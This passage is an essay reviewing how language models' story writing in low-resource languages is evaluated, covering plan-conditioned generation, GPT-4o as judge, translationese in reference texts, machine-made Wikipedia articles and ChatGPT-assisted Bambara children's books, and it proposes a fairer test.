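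Less famous folktales avoid this problem, but a model may fail on them because it does not know the tale. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) tested models' knowledge of *yokai*, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore, and found that models trained on Japanese text beat English-centred ones. If a model is asked for a particular *yokai* story, a bad answer could reflect weak Japanese or a lack of knowledge about the creature.

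Testers can make up for a model's missing knowledge by supplying the plot, but that makes the writing easier. Razumovskaia and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model whose training text was about 80% English, an English plan and asked for the story in German, Italian or Russian. The plan was a list of characters and objects, a short outline, or answers to four questions about the setup, the conflict, the solution and the ending. Native speakers then rated the stories, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

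| Source of the story | Follows the plan | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, list of characters and objects | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| PaLM, outline | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| PaLM, four questions answered | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| mT5, a smaller multilingual model | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Google Translate, given the whole English story | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

With the most detailed plan, PaLM's coherence rose from around 0.5 to 0.69, while the differences in fluency were not statistically significant. The plan itself supplied some of the coherence that the score is supposed to measure. Stories from that plan were also about a third shorter than those from the list, which left less room for contradictions.

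Fluency alone is a misleading measure of mT5, which was the most fluent model but wrote nearly the same story whatever plan it received. The team had fine-tuned it on three stories per language, and it was probably repeating one of them.

### What simple prose hides

Children's stories use short sentences and common words, so a model has few chances to make mistakes. Patil and colleagues trained a Hindi model with only five million parameters, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave its stories 8.45 out of 10 for grammar and 6.37 for context, a measure closer to coherence. A version with 54 million parameters scored 8.91 and 7.73. Even the smaller model scored near the top for grammar, so the grammar scale has little room left to separate good models from very good ones.

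The scores may also be too high, because no person rated the stories. The paper prints one by the five-million-parameter model about a boy called Mohan, which uses the Hindi word for "toy" about twenty times. In one sentence, Mohan sees that the toy is "making the toys of their toy even more beautiful". GPT-4o compared this story with one it had generated itself, and described both as having a similar narrative structure and a positive ending. Patil and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that their model writes coherent and fluent stories. Most of the sentences in Mohan's story are simple and grammatical, but they make very little sense together.

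The same study gives another example of tokenisers distorting measures of prediction. OpenAI's tokeniser produced the lowest loss in all three languages (0.149 in Hindi, against 0.518 for one designed for Indian languages) but also the lowest-rated stories.

Skill with children's stories may not extend to other kinds of text. Agarwal and colleagues tuned a translation model on stories in African languages, and its average score on new stories rose from 11.9 to 24.9. After tuning, the model generally did worse on FLORES-200, a standard translation test with very different subject matter, though a few language pairs improved. Nobody seems to have made the equivalent comparison for original writing.

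A story with few cultural details offers fewer opportunities for error, so a raw count of mistakes can understate a model's weakness in a language. In *TALES*, stories in low-resource Indian languages had a median of 11 fewer culture-specific items, such as foods or customs, than stories in English, yet they had more misrepresentations.

### References written in translation

These collections are attractive for their parallel versions, but most of those are translations, so scoring a model by its resemblance to them could reward translationese (wording that sounds translated). In the ASPEN experiments, Google Translate scored 70.4 for overlap with the reference stories, and PaLM's best version scored 22.7. Most of that gap exists because Google Translate was translating the same story as the reference, while PaLM had to invent the details. The scores therefore don't measure how much of Google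 Translate's advantage comes from translationese.

Razumovskaia and colleagues also used MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of machine texts resembles a set of human ones. Google Translate averaged 0.73, below the 0.89 for PaLM's most detailed plan, and they suspect translationese is the cause. I doubt it, because Google Translate scored 0.99 in German and 1.00 in Italian. Its average is low only because it scored 0.20 in Russian, which had seven stories, and PaLM's outline version also scored 0.20 there. The human texts were themselves translations from English, so the comparison could hardly detect translationese.

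A clean test of the claim that translated references favour translationese would take two versions of the same story, one idiomatic and one translated-sounding, and score both against a translated reference and against one by a native author. Without such a study, the claim rests on reasoning, though the reasoning is strong, because overlap scores reward wording that matches the reference.

Training on translated stories seems to hurt performance. A Hindi model trained on translated TinyStories scored 6.39 overall, while the same model trained on new Hindi stories scored 8.16. Patil and colleagues blame foreign names, unnatural phrasing and noise from the translation software. But GPT-4o mini wrote the new stories and GPT-4o did the scoring, so a bias in GPT-4o toward text like its own could account for part of the difference.

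### Translations that pass for native writing

Wikipedia is the other obvious source of reference text, but in small languages many of its articles were made with Wikipedia's translation tool or mainly by automated accounts. An audit in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) as made in one of these ways, compared with 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European languages. The audit identified automated accounts by usernames ending in "bot", so it may have missed some.

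Other editions have similar histories. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of automatically created pages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) describes articles with whole sections that translation tools mistranslated or left in the original language. A filter that looks for foreign scripts would miss leftover English in a Yoruba article. The manager of the Greenlandic edition began the job by deleting almost everything in it, according to a magazine report quoted by Pam (2025), in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*.

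In 2020 it emerged that someone who did not speak Scots had created or edited half of the articles in the Scots Wikipedia. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) calls the result "a parody of Scots" and advises caution with any data or tools based on the edition before it was cleaned up. A fluency test that used that edition as a reference would have given real Scots lower scores.

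With enough editing, translated text can become good reading material, as the Bambara books show. ChatGPT could not write intelligible Bambara at the time, so Malian authors used it to write in English or French. They then ran the result through Google Translate or an online dictionary called Glosbe and corrected the Bambara until it read naturally. For ten of the books, Tapo and colleagues counted 166 instructions to ChatGPT about the story:

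- 50 adapted the content to Malian life;
- 37 made the language easier for the intended age;
- 30 improved the style;
- 21 changed the plot or other narrative elements;
- 11 removed idioms that would not survive translation;
- 17 asked for ideas or a first draft.

All of this happened before there was any Bambara text to correct. None of the stories that ChatGPT developed with little human help met the team's standards for depicting Mali. The finished library has 174 books, 16 of them in other Malian languages, and most of the children in the pilot reading sessions learned to read Bambara with it. This is good evidence that the books are usable, but the sessions did not compare their language with that of books originally written in Bambara.

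Tapo and colleagues suggest that the books could also help ease the shortage of digital text in Bambara. They could, but a researcher who later used them as samples of native writing would be testing models against edited machine translation. Some of the plots are also adapted from famous novels, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and the Chinese classic *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would need new stories by people who write in the target language, and the testers would keep these offline until the models had finished. Asking each writer how they wrote the story would exclude most undisclosed translations. The writers and the models would work from the same short briefs, such as "a fisherman's daughter wants to sell the boat", which would include no plot or famous title. Thirty briefs might be enough to start with, as long as some call for a letter or a news report, so that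 the result doesn't depend too heavily on old storytelling formulas and children's vocabulary.

Each model would also answer every brief in English, at the same length. Readers would not know which stories people had written. They would mark grammar errors, unnatural wording and contradictions separately and report each per thousand words. The human stories would show how strict the readers are, and the English ones would show how many contradictions the model produces even in English. Counting the names, foods and customs in each story would also help, because a model can avoid mistakes by leaving them out.

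Someone still has to find good writers in languages where few people publish. But the Bambara team, which used ChatGPT to write first drafts, finished its library in about six months, and writing thirty short texts is a much smaller job, even without ChatGPT.
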